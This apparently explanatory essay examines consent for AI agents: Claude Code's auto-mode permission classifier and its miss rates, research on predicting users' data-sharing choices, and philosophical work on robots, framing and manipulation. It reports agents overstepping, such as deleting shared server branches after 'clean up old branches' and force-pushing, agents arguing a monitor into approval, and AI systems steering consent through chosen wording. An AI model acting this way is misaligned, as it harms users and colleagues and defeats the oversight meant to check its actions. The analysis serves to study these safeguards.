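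Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

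In many of the manual sessions, the user had presumably clicked "approve" on the harmful act, but the grading still counted it as unrequested. That seems right, because someone who approves a command without reading it has given actual consent but not informed consent.

### How auto mode decides what the user has authorised

Software that forecasts what users will click would be easy to build. A program that always predicted a yes would be right about 97% of the time. In the tester study, it would have been right about 86% of the time and let every dangerous command through. Anthropic designed the classifier to check whether what a user has said covers what the agent is about to do, not to predict the user's answer. It is a terrible predictor of the testers' answers, since its decisions differed from theirs on 806 of the 1,053 commands.

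Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then allows most file reading, and most edits inside the project folder, without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second language model. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, this model receives the user's messages, the commands the agent has run or wants to run, and a project file of standing instructions. It compares the new command with a list of block rules, covering acts such as irreversible deletion or sending data outside the company, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for.

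Most commands match no block rule and need no authority beyond the task. For the rest, the classifier is instructed to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It reads "Can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Some acts require the user to have named the target. For example, the agent may not open a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) in another organisation's repository unless the user named that repository. It may copy material from a sensitive file into a message or a commit only if the user named both the file and the destination.

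An act can fail this test even if the user would gladly have approved it. Auto mode therefore relies mainly on actual consent, read narrowly, rather than hypothetical consent. No instruction can authorise certain acts while auto mode is on. To send secrets to an outside service, for example, the user must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

A refusal has a wider effect than a yes. If the user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching acts that it would normally allow. The agent can't lift the restriction by concluding that the user has finished the review. The classifier finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation each time, but Claude Code summarises long conversations to shorten them. If the summary leaves out the message with the restriction, the restriction is lost. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any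 restriction that must hold.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so the agent's claims can't count as evidence that it has permission. An agent trying to finish a task can produce sentences such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", which might sway the classifier. When Anthropic included both the agent's messages and the output of its commands, the classifier did worse at spotting overreach.

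The same problem arises when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so anything in it looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction before handing it over, while it is still possible to tell that an agent wrote it.

Leaving out the agent's side of the conversation removes context that the classifier sometimes needs. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned it, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. A bare "yes" from the user would presumably also be hard to interpret without the question it answered. Anthropic tried removing the user's messages too, leaving only the commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous acts but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The classifier needs the user's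 messages to establish permission, though it misreads them more often than anything else.

### "Clean up old branches"

In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on a developer's computer, and others are on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. Claude Code listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete every match.

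The command was clearly related to the user's instruction, but the agent had made at least three choices that the instruction left open. It chose the server's branches over the local ones, decided what counted as old, and took "clean up" to mean "delete". Under the classifier's rules, the user had not authorised any of these choices, and since the deletion was destructive and hard to undo, auto mode is supposed to block it.

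Suppose, to extend the example, that the pattern matches 30 branches and colleagues created 12 of them. Different replies from the user would then cover different acts:

| What the user has said | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Finding old branches and proposing what to do with them, and perhaps deleting local ones that nobody needs |
| "Delete the old login-test branch on the server" | That branch only |
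| Yes to deleting one server branch, an hour earlier | That branch only, even though the new command is similar |
| "Yes, delete them", after seeing the list of 30 | All 30 as far as her own consent goes, but she may have no authority over the 12 her colleagues created |

Suppose a forecast gave a 90% chance that she would approve all 30 deletions if asked. This would help in deciding whether to interrupt her, but it wouldn't change the right-hand column, because her approval covers only what she agreed to, even if she would have agreed to more.

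Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. It missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. On 10,000 ordinary commands from Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but found something in the conversation that looked like approval and didn't check whether it covered the specific action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic has tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every attempt so far has done more harm than good.

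The classifier has two stages. A quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one stopped and decides whether to release it. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching acts but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands. About 10 points of the 17% miss rate therefore come from the second stage releasing acts that the first had correctly stopped. The extra reasoning greatly reduced the number of ordinary commands blocked, but it also seems to have given the classifier more chances to interpret the user's words as permitting the command.

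Agents make the same mistake without a classifier. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had authorised.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched the checks off, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reads every command. The tester study suggests that few people read that carefully.

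### How far auto mode became the default

Auto mode launched on 24 March 2026 as an option that users had to turn on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described it as a mode where Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". The mode was available to all users by 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported the same day in *PSA* (2026).

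The change for business customers followed within weeks. According to Anthropic's changelog, on 28 September interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code began to start in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider, unless someone had configured a different mode. Anthropic's documentation also lists auto mode as the default for these sessions in recent versions. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team.

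Organisations can disable auto mode, and users who had already chosen another mode keep that mode. Some sessions in which a script runs Claude Code with nobody watching switched to auto mode on 29 September and back to the manual default on 16 October.

Making auto mode the default changed how users consent to it. In March, developers had to turn auto mode on, so anyone who used it had agreed to let software review commands for them. Now a developer who does nothing gets auto mode and a notice, which in the terminal appears once at the top of a session. Anthropic asks for agreement only from people who had previously set a different mode, and those who decline keep their setting.

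Anthropic could reply that some mode has to be the default and that nobody chose manual mode either. That is a fair point, especially if people in manual mode were approving most dangerous commands without reading them. But a notice is a weak basis for a decision that will cover thousands of later actions. Users who reject 39% of plans might well think about a single setup question on what the software may approve without asking them.

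### Predicting what a person would share

Auto mode interprets instructions a user has already given. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), by Wu, Yang and colleagues, describes a system that predicts how the user would answer a new request. It predicts, for example, whether she would let an assistant give her passport number to a travel-booking tool. Earlier researchers had built similar predictors for smartphone apps, but those covered a short, fixed list of permissions, while AI agents regularly have to handle new kinds of data.

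Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the US and asked them to train an imaginary assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants saw what data the assistant would share and with which tool. They could answer "yes, always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never share". Because the requests were imaginary, the data behind the forecasts show only what people say they would permit.

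The predictor has two parts. The first is a language model that receives a description of the person (age range, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy) and a list of her past decisions, and then predicts her next one. The second uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations. It represents each person u and each request r as a list of numbers, e_u and e_r, and adjusts these so that people who gave similar answers end up with similar lists. It then scores how likely a yes is by the dot product

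score(u, r) = e_u · e_r.

Suppose Ana and several hundred other people have given similar answers, and most of the others let a tax tool see their address. Ana's score for that request will be high even though nobody has asked her about it. The combined system adds its most confident recommendations, which cover 35% of requests, as text in the language model's prompt, alongside Ana's past decisions.

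The table gives the results, with one row added for comparison: a program that always predicts a yes.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of refusals predicted as a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering alone | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Language model with the person's own answers | 84.4% | 17.9% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 15.2% |
| Both combined, with none of the person's past answers | 66.9% | 30.6% |
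| Always predicting a yes | 69.3% | 100% |

About 69% of the answers in the test data were yes, so the program that always answers yes was slightly more accurate than the system when the system had no personal history. The system was far better at recognising refusals, which probably matters more because data can't be unshared. Adding a user's past answers from one to four scenarios raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

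The system can also decide only the requests it is confident about. Its accuracy then rises to 94.4%, but it decides just 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would get one or two wrong and leave about 74 to the user, whereas it would get about 15 wrong if it decided all 100.

These errors varied by person and by kind of data. The system made no mistakes for 12.7% of participants. It was right 49% of the time for one participant, who was happy to share in areas like travel and health but mostly refused in finance and shopping. Accuracy was 100% for fitness goals but only 59.1% for payment details, where nearly all the errors were refusals. The system would serve people with unusual or varied preferences worst, and they may most need to be asked.

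Wu and colleagues also tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers, which leaves out cases where participants wanted to be asked again. For data that a task needed, participants chose "always" about 34% of the time and "never" about 11%, so more than half of their answers included "ask me next time". A system that predicts a yes in those cases may be right, but it ignores the request to be asked.

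The study also suggests that people's answers depend heavily on what they know. When the assistant asked for data that the task didn't need, participants shared it about 78% of the time if they wrongly believed it was needed, and about 38% of the time if they realised it wasn't. The participants who noticed may have been more cautious in general, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. A predictor trained on the first group's answers would learn to forecast uninformed consent.

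### Other people's answers and standing delegation

Other people's answers are evidence of what Ana would say, but she hasn't said it, and other people have no authority over her data. If accuracy were all that mattered, it would be hard to object to counting a forecast based on their answers as her permission. Collaborative filtering alone did almost as well as the language model that used a person's own answers, and human assistants also rely on what they know about people in general.

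Her past answers don't settle a new request either. If she said "always share" about giving her fitness goals to a diet app, she hasn't agreed to give the app her diagnosis. A system that shares the diagnosis on that basis reads the permission she did give too broadly, as the classifier did with "clean up the PR".

Ana can correct a forecast based on her own answers by answering differently, but a forecast based on other people's answers can change while she does nothing. If many people who used to answer as she did become more relaxed about sharing their location, her assistant may start sharing hers. Her own history may not prevent this, because Wu and colleagues found that the combined system still tended to follow recommendations from similar users when those recommendations were wrong.

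Standing delegation, in which a person agrees once to let the system predict her later answers, is the most plausible way for forecasts to count as permission. If Ana agrees to this knowingly, the authority comes from her, and the crowd's data only affect how well the system predicts her answers. A mistaken forecast is then more like an error by an assistant she appointed than an act she never authorised.

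This depends on what Ana agreed to. When Alice lets Rob book any hotel below a certain price, she can tell in advance which bookings the permission covers. Ana can't do the same with "Share whatever you predict I would share," because she can't work out the forecasts herself. To give informed consent, she would need to know at least roughly how often the system is wrong. If it decided everything, it would share about 15% of the things she would have refused, and it does worse for people with varied preferences. She could also limit the delegation, for example by excluding financial data or letting the system act only on high-confidence forecasts. Wu and colleagues suggest both kinds of limit, along with ways for users to revoke permissions and give feedback.

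Consent given once may also go out of date. According to the IEEE Computer Society's summary of the 2018 article *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent*, software can give notice for the party that wants consent and choose an answer for the person who gives it. The article argues that this may improve on take-it-or-leave-it forms, but that the aim should be continual consent, with the two sides building something like a partnership.

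Under standing delegation, the more questions the system answers for Ana, the fewer chances it has to detect that she has changed her mind. The first questions it stops asking her are the ones whose answers it predicts most confidently. It could ask her a small random sample of the questions it would otherwise answer for her. If it asked one in 20, she would still avoid 95% of those interruptions, and a run of unexpected refusals would show that its forecasts no longer match her preferences.

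## A robot that may act only on informed consent

Claude Code's auto mode starts from a task the user has set and works out what the user's instructions cover. In 2019 Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, sketched a household robot that starts with no permission at all. It acts only when it is confident that its owner wants the act done and understands the consequences. Demski offered this as a rough alternative to value learning, in which an AI works out what people value and tries to bring about as much of it as possible. Even if his robot were sure that its owner would be happier with a tidy kitchen, it would not tidy the kitchen unless it was also confident that it had the owner's informed consent.

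### The instruction booklet

Demski argues that a robot that needs consent for everything it does can still sit in the house without breaking that rule, because its owner put it there. Watching her is more of a problem, because the robot has to watch her to work out what she consents to, but she may not know that it is watching. It assumes that she does know, because the packaging carried prominent warnings, and it may shut itself off if it comes to think she missed them.

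The robot then waits until it is confident that she has read the booklet. The booklet advises her to begin by telling the robot that she consents to discussing what her commands mean. The robot may then ask clarifying questions and point out consequences she seems to have overlooked. If she skips this step, the robot will often ignore a command without explaining why, since she hasn't agreed to explanations either. One commenter on the proposal gave an example of a misunderstanding that such a discussion could prevent, in which Alice asks for coffee in bed and the robot checks whether she wants it poured there.

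She can also invite the robot to discuss how they might work together. It may then ask what she likes and where she struggles, and suggest ways to help. But it won't choose its questions to learn as much as possible about her values and private life, even though the answers could make it far more useful. Someone who agreed to talk about household tasks wouldn't expect such questioning. Even asking whether a subject is off limits may be an intrusion. The robot also has to be careful about what it infers, because she may reveal things by accident. Demski isn't sure whether it may gently encourage her to open up. Perhaps people expect such encouragement in any conversation, or perhaps the booklet could warn her about it.

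A warning may not protect her much. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that got people to disclose intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. The paper argues that people may be unable to resist such social cues even when they know how the robot works, much as filmgoers grow attached to characters they know are fictional.

### The confused golem

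Demski uses a thought experiment to show that respecting autonomy can mean letting suffering continue. A golem, an artificial creature, hates every moment of its existence and would prefer to die, but it can't admit this to itself and thinks it loves life. It might realise the truth if it thought about the question for long enough, but not any time soon. Demski thinks respecting the golem's autonomy means not killing it. On this view, someone may talk with the golem about what it wants, but may not set out to convince it that it wants to die.

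The golem would consent under idealized conditions but actually refuses, and Demski follows the refusal. The limit on persuasion depends on the speaker's aim, so the same sentences could be acceptable from someone who wants the golem to think and unacceptable from someone who wants a particular answer. A robot that could predict how each sentence would affect the answer would find it harder to keep those aims separate.

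### Inferred and explicit consent

Demski doesn't require the owner to say yes. If the robot knows she likes cream in her coffee, it can add the cream without asking. He thinks that strictly requiring explicit consent would force her to approve every movement of the robot's arms. He also thinks it would put too much weight on dictionary English, since a glance is sometimes enough to show consent. A spoken yes can also fail to show consent, for example when she says it under duress.

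Demski probably overstates the case against explicit consent, because an owner can explicitly approve a task and leave the details open, as someone does when she lets a piercer choose the needle. But he accepts that explicit consent has the main advantage of causing fewer misunderstandings. He would therefore require the robot to be more confident when more is at stake. A fairly good guess might be enough for cream, but only an explicit yes would make the robot confident enough to sell the car. The robot would then have to judge what is important, which Demski concedes creates new safety problems. For example, it wouldn't ask before selling the car if it mistook the sale for a minor errand.

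In the comments he gave a rough definition, in which the owner consents to X if she wants X and understands the consequences of the robot doing it. Here X is something like a probability distribution over the plans the robot might carry out. The definition requires no act of agreeing, which fits Hurd's view that consent is a state of mind. If consent has to be communicated, a robot that infers her state of mind without any signal from her has only a predicted yes, however confident it is.

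### What the owner has to understand

Demski thinks the owner can give informed consent to the robot walking to the shop for bananas, even though nobody understands all the consequences of any action. The walk disturbs the air slightly, and in time this may change which hurricanes hit which cities. But if the robot walked in just the right way to cause a series of hurricanes and, through them, an economic collapse, the owner would have to consent to that separately.

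To tell these cases apart, the robot needs a measure of how far the results depart from what she expects. Demski compares this to the problem of impact measures, which are attempts to quantify how much an AI changes the world so that designers can penalise excessive changes. An impact measure should also ignore the ordinary reshuffling of hurricanes but count a foreseeable change in the damage they do. He doesn't offer such a measure for consent.

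The robot also has to infer what its owner believes and wants, but her behaviour often has several possible explanations. If she walks past a full bin, she may not want it emptied, may not have noticed it, or may be putting it off. Demski admits that his proposal faces essentially all the conceptual difficulties of value learning and possibly more, because people's beliefs and wants are not fully rational and the robot needs to know both.

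Some people can't give informed consent at all. A robot that waited for a baby's consent could never change a nappy. There may also be consequences that no adult is able to understand, and Demski asks whether the robot should simply follow people's preferences about those. That would bring value learning back for some of the decisions where a mistake could be most serious. (He also leaves open how the robot could ever get consent from everyone its actions affect.)

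### Autonomy as a safeguard

One commenter asked why designers should build in respect for autonomy. If people value autonomy, a successful value learner will discover this and respect it. If they don't, why impose it on them?

Demski replied that the same argument would count against corrigibility, a disposition to let people correct the system or shut it down. Designers want corrigibility in case value learning goes wrong, and he wants a consent requirement for the same reason. The requirement would guard against the evil genie who grants a wish in a disastrous way, because the owner would have to understand what she was asking for. It would also prevent much manipulation of people's preferences, since that usually involves fooling them.

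The commenter argued that people want a corrigible AI because it helps them reach other goals, but probably want autonomy for its own sake, so a value learner should come to respect autonomy even if it doesn't become corrigible. The commenter accepted, though, that built-in respect for autonomy could be useful as insurance. Another commenter thought consent might be easier to learn than human values because it is less complex. But they argued that while a somewhat corrigible AI would try to become more corrigible because its users would prefer that, an AI that is only somewhat good at respecting consent has no similar reason to improve.

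Demski's case for insurance seems sound as long as most of the robot's mistakes are harmless. If it wrongly concludes that its owner hasn't consented, she goes without coffee, whereas a value learner that is wrong about her values may act on the mistake. The insurance protects her much less if the robot often infers consent she hasn't given, or if it can itself produce the signs of consent.

### Choosing among true sentences

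Suppose the robot has overcome all these difficulties and can also predict how each true sentence it might say would affect its owner's answer. It wants to propose something and must make sure she understands the consequences. Ten facts are relevant to her decision, but she only has the patience to hear four of them.

There are 210 ways to choose four facts from ten. If the order matters there are 5,040 possible disclosures, and if each fact can be put in two ways there are 80,640, all of them true. A human adviser picks one without knowing exactly how it will affect her answer, but the robot knows the chance of a yes for each. Reciting all ten facts wouldn't solve the problem, because she would stop listening at some point and the robot would know which facts she had heard by then. Choosing the four that matter most to her wouldn't solve it either if three important facts favour the act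 and three count against it, because the robot would still have to leave out two, and it knows how leaving out each pair would affect her answer.

Demski might reply that she hasn't agreed to let the robot choose its sentences for their effect on her answer. His robot isn't allowed plans she wouldn't expect, and she presumably doesn't expect this one. That rules out deliberate steering, but the robot still has to say something, and it would know how whatever it said would affect her answer.

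### Framing experiments

The effect can be large even when the facts stay the same and only the wording changes. The best-known medical example comes from McNeil and colleagues, who reported it in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some of them read how many people survive each treatment and others read how many die. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the figures, which are per 100 people treated:

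| | Surgery | Radiation | Share choosing radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival wording | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five | All live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five | 18% |
| Mortality wording | 10 die during or soon after surgery, 32 by the end of one year, 66 by the end of five | None die during treatment, 23 by the end of one year, 78 by the end of five | 44% |

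Physicians were as susceptible to the wording as patients. If the groups given each wording were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in 100 would choose differently depending on the wording. That means at least 26 of the 82 who choose surgery after the survival wording, or about 32%, would not choose it after the other wording. A robot seeking consent to surgery could get 82% or 56% agreement by wording the same numbers differently.

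Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems more important than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. People automatically see a white circle as white and round even from an angle in dim light, but they don't automatically convert these two descriptions into a common form. A robot could do the conversion for its owner, for example by always giving survival rates, but choosing that form could itself affect the owner's decision, since the choice of form made a 26-point difference in this experiment.

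Giving both sets of figures isn't necessarily neutral either. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw both leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures.

Larger differences appear when the descriptions aren't fully equivalent. According to *What do we know about communicating risk?*, few patients with high blood pressure would have refused treatment when they read the proportion by which it cut their risk. Refusals rose to 23% when they read the absolute reduction, 32% when they read how many people had to take the treatment for one to benefit, and 56% when they read their own probability of benefiting. The version that got the fewest refusals also left out how big the risk was, since cutting a risk from 6% to 4% and cutting it from 0.6% to 0.4% are both reductions of a third.

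Most of these choices are hypothetical, and real ones may be harder to shift. *Strategies for Increasing Recruitment to Randomised Controlled Trials* covers a 1986 experiment in which doctors recruited patients for a cancer study. Some doctors disclosed everything, and others decided for themselves what to tell patients. Of the patients who got full disclosure, 82% joined, compared with 93% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider when patients only said whether they would be willing to join, at 65% against 88%.

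People's beliefs can also change while their decisions stay much the same. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes an online experiment in which 584 people read a consent form for an imaginary trial of a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. One group read that they had a very small chance of benefiting, and the other read only that benefit wasn't guaranteed. The second group was not significantly more willing to take part, but it estimated a significantly higher chance of improving. A robot that checked only for changes in people's answers would miss this difference in belief.

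In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the general rule that rational people must make the same choice whichever of two equivalent wordings they hear. One reason to agree with him is that listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice of words. A doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that she recommends the operation, and it is sensible to take the hint. A robot that picks the survival wording because it is more likely to get consent therefore gives its owner a false hint, even though everything it says is true.

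The robot could instead choose the wording that leaves people with the most accurate beliefs, whatever they then decide. This rule sometimes favours a reassuring version. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* reviews ways to describe side effects so that the warning doesn't help to cause them. In the one study it found that measured how likely people thought the side effects were, both the positive and the negative wording led people to overestimate the risk, but estimates were closer to the truth with the positive wording.

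Accuracy can't settle the lung cancer case, because someone could understand both versions perfectly and still answer them differently. The robot could toss a coin to choose which version to present. The owner's answer would then depend partly on chance, but the robot would no longer control it.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Whether the robot manipulates its owner by choosing its words depends on what manipulation is, and there are three main accounts. In the first, manipulation is covert influence, which works because the person doesn't notice it or doesn't know its purpose. In the second, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, changing a person's decision without giving them a reason to consider. In the third, manipulation is exploiting a weakness, such as tiredness, fear or loneliness.

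They give different verdicts on the three ways of asking Ana to share her health records:

| How the assistant asks | Covert influence | Bypassing reason | Exploiting weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure that she understands | No, unless the assistant secretly chose it to get a refusal | No | No |
| Short neutral question | Yes, if the assistant chose it because it gets more agreement | No, because she reasons normally from too few facts | Only if ignorance counts as a weakness |
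| Waiting until she is tired and stressing the saving | Yes, unless she knows why it waited | Partly, because tiredness isn't a reason but the saving is | Yes |

The late-evening approach is wrong on all three accounts, for different reasons, but each account has a problem. On the covertness account, the approach would be acceptable if the assistant told Ana that it had waited because she agrees more readily when she is tired. She might still be too tired to resist, and Berzuk and colleagues' argument suggests that knowing about an influence often isn't enough to stop it. Bypassing reason is hard to distinguish from ordinary emphasis, because everything the assistant stresses may be relevant. The weakness account depends on the assistant's motive. An assistant that asks at eleven at night because Ana only gets home at half past ten isn't exploiting her tiredness, even if it gets the same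 yes.

None of them clearly condemns the short question when it is the assistant's usual wording. But Ana's yes is a problem because she lacks information, which can make consent invalid even without manipulation. Bromwich and Millum offer a way to connect the two problems through control. In one of their examples, Yadira knows that Dashawn worries about refugees, so she asks him for fifty dollars for a refugee charity and plans to keep the money. She controls his decision because she knows which fact would change it and tells him something false instead. Leaving out a fact can have the same effect. A doctor who lists a drug's side effects but omits a serious one tells no lie, but implies that the list is complete.

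This fits Ana's assistant quite well. It knows that she would refuse many of the requests she approves if she had the missing facts, and its silence misleads her if she assumes it would have mentioned anything important. The description fits less well if she knows that the short question is only a summary.

The philosopher Neil Manson would be more lenient about small influences. He argues that deception invalidates consent only when it hides a strong deal breaker, meaning a fact that would still have put the person off if her life had gone somewhat differently. Bromwich and Millum reply that she was deceived in her actual life, and that the deceiver controls her decision as long as the lie changes it. Their reply matters more when the asker can forecast answers well. A robot that knows who is nearly undecided needs only a slight influence to get the answer it wants, and Manson's view would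 excuse many of those cases.

### Kumar's babysitter

In *Consent across power differentials* (July 2024), the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar posed a broader version of the problem, asking how someone with a great deal of control over another person can respect that person's wishes. The more powerful person can manipulate any sign they use to check that they are respecting those wishes, and may do so without meaning to.

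Kumar's example is a babysitter who wants to respect a child's preferences. She knows from experience how the setting, including her own manner, affects what the child will notice, feel, ask for and do. He will want to paint if she brings out the paints, and to go outside if she leaves them in the cupboard. She can ask him what he would like to do, but however she arranges the room, she has already influenced his answer.

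Many abuses of power, such as colonisation in the name of "civilising" people, involve someone with their own agenda. Kumar sets those aside and asks what problems remain when the powerful party acts out of love or strong moral conviction. The power may come from physical force or allies, but also from intelligence, speed or knowledge, which an advanced AI might have in abundance.

When a robot can influence the answer to its request, a yes is weaker evidence that the person is willing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to lend her ladder. If a neighbour asks, she says yes 95% of the time when she is willing and 10% of the time when she isn't, so a yes makes it about 90% likely that she is willing. A robot that knows how to ask in a way that gets a yes might get one 95% of the time when she is willing and 90% of the time when she isn't.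 A yes to the robot makes it only about 51% likely that she is willing, up from 50% before it asked.

The robot may mislead her without trying to. If it tries several ways of asking and keeps the ones after which she seems content, it may end up with ones that make her content regardless of what she wants. Another check, such as asking whether she felt free to refuse, gives it another answer it can influence. A commenter compared this to powerful people who dislike sycophants but still end up surrounded by them, because the sycophants learn not to seem sycophantic.

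One of the criteria for valid consent in Singh's *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) is that the person giving it is not under the asker's power or influence. Read strictly, this criterion would invalidate nearly every yes the child gives the babysitter. Singh also thinks checking some of his criteria would take extensive dialogue with the user. That dialogue would give a system with good forecasts more chances to influence her.

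### Recourse and smaller differences in power

Kumar thinks a single round of questions followed by an act is too simple. Respecting someone also means giving her recourse, room to change her mind and time to notice things she couldn't have anticipated. For Ana's assistant, this would remove much of the benefit of asking late in the evening, because most of those yeses would become refusals after a week's thought.

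But recourse works only if the act can be undone, and sharing her records can't be. It also fails if the assistant talks to Ana throughout the week and influences how she reconsiders as easily as it influenced her first answer. She would need someone else to turn to, such as a friend or an adviser the assistant can't influence. Otherwise the assistant can manipulate her later approval too.

Kumar also suggests, more ambitiously, that the only true solution may be to reduce differences in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, though he doesn't believe anyone can remove the differences completely. Several commenters objected. Parents who gave up their power over small children would be abandoning their duty to look after them. One commenter would want a friendly superintelligence to keep people away from dangers too complex for them to make an informed decision about. Another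 suggested that the stronger party build an accurate model of the weaker one, run it at equal speed and power, and negotiate with it. That would be fairer than ignoring the weaker party, but only the model would have agreed. Kumar told another commenter that he was very wary of the idea that less capable people should mainly receive care, because it invites paternalism.

An unequal relationship can also be wrong even if the weaker person's consent counts. Rees and Ichikawa, in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, argue that predatory sexual relations across a large power imbalance, such as between professors and students, are wrong, though some are consensual. If they are right, people could have good reason to limit a robot's power over its owner even if she can consent to some of what it proposes.

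Designers could reduce the robot's power over the owner's answer, which is the power that matters most here, without making it worse at housework. Someone else could write the disclosures, the owner could decide when she takes questions, and the robot could work without forecasting her replies. A commenter made a related point about children's privacy, that it is easier not to know what children are doing than to know and not interfere.

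This would be difficult for Demski's robot, because it relies on a detailed model of its owner to infer consent from a glance. The same model would help it predict how she will react to each way of asking. A robot that needs an explicit yes to a text somebody else wrote can work with a much cruder model of her. Demski doesn't consider this advantage of explicit consent.

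## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would accept

A robot can wait for an explicit yes only if its owner can give one. Hospitals regularly treat people who can't, because they are unconscious or sedated, or have advanced dementia. I.M. Matters (2010) describes a US study of 3,746 people who died aged 60 or over. For 42.5% of them, someone had to make decisions about treatment at the end of life, and 70.3% of that group (about three in ten of everyone in the study) could no longer decide for themselves. Medicine therefore already has rules for acting on hypothetical consent, and researchers have measured how well people predict each other's choices.

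### Emergencies, advance directives and substituted judgment

In an emergency, doctors may give an unconscious patient treatment that can't wait, such as a blood transfusion, unless they know she has refused it. They rely on the very general prediction that nearly everyone wants to survive.

If there is more time, doctors look for an advance directive, a document in which someone who can still make decisions records which treatments she would want later, or who should decide for her. Instructions in a directive are actual consent or refusal, given in advance. But most people never write one, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes, and the directives that exist often don't cover the situation that arises. For example, a woman may have refused a ventilator if she is in a permanent coma without saying whether she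 would accept one for a week of pneumonia.

When no directive settles the matter, the decision usually passes to a surrogate, often a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgment, making the decision the patient would have made if she could. A son deciding about dialysis for his comatose mother has to ask what she would have chosen, even if he would choose differently. The main alternative is the best-interests standard, which asks what would do most for her well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this decision is the right one. A more accurate prediction helps only with the factual question.

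*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) starts with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose brain went without oxygen during a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. S had never written an advance directive, and her family is sharply divided, with her husband on one side and her parents on the other, over what she would choose.

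### How accurately relatives predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. In one scenario, patients imagined being in a coma after a stroke, on a ventilator and with little chance of waking, and said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

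Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted her wishes no better than next of kin did, and surrogates who had discussed those wishes with her did no better either. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. The discussions may therefore increase surrogates' confidence but not their accuracy.

It is hard to tell how good 68% is without knowing how many patients gave the more common answer. A 2013 study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reports enough detail to check this. It asked 200 pairs about a clot-dissolving drug called tPA and several alternatives. The last two columns of the table follow from its counts:

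| Choice | Surrogates correct | Score from always predicting the more common answer | Patients with the less common answer whom surrogates identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| tPA or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

In all three cases, the surrogates would have done better by ignoring what they knew about the patient and giving the more common answer. They recognised only 12 of the 67 patients who wanted something unusual, even though a relative's knowledge should be most useful for these patients.

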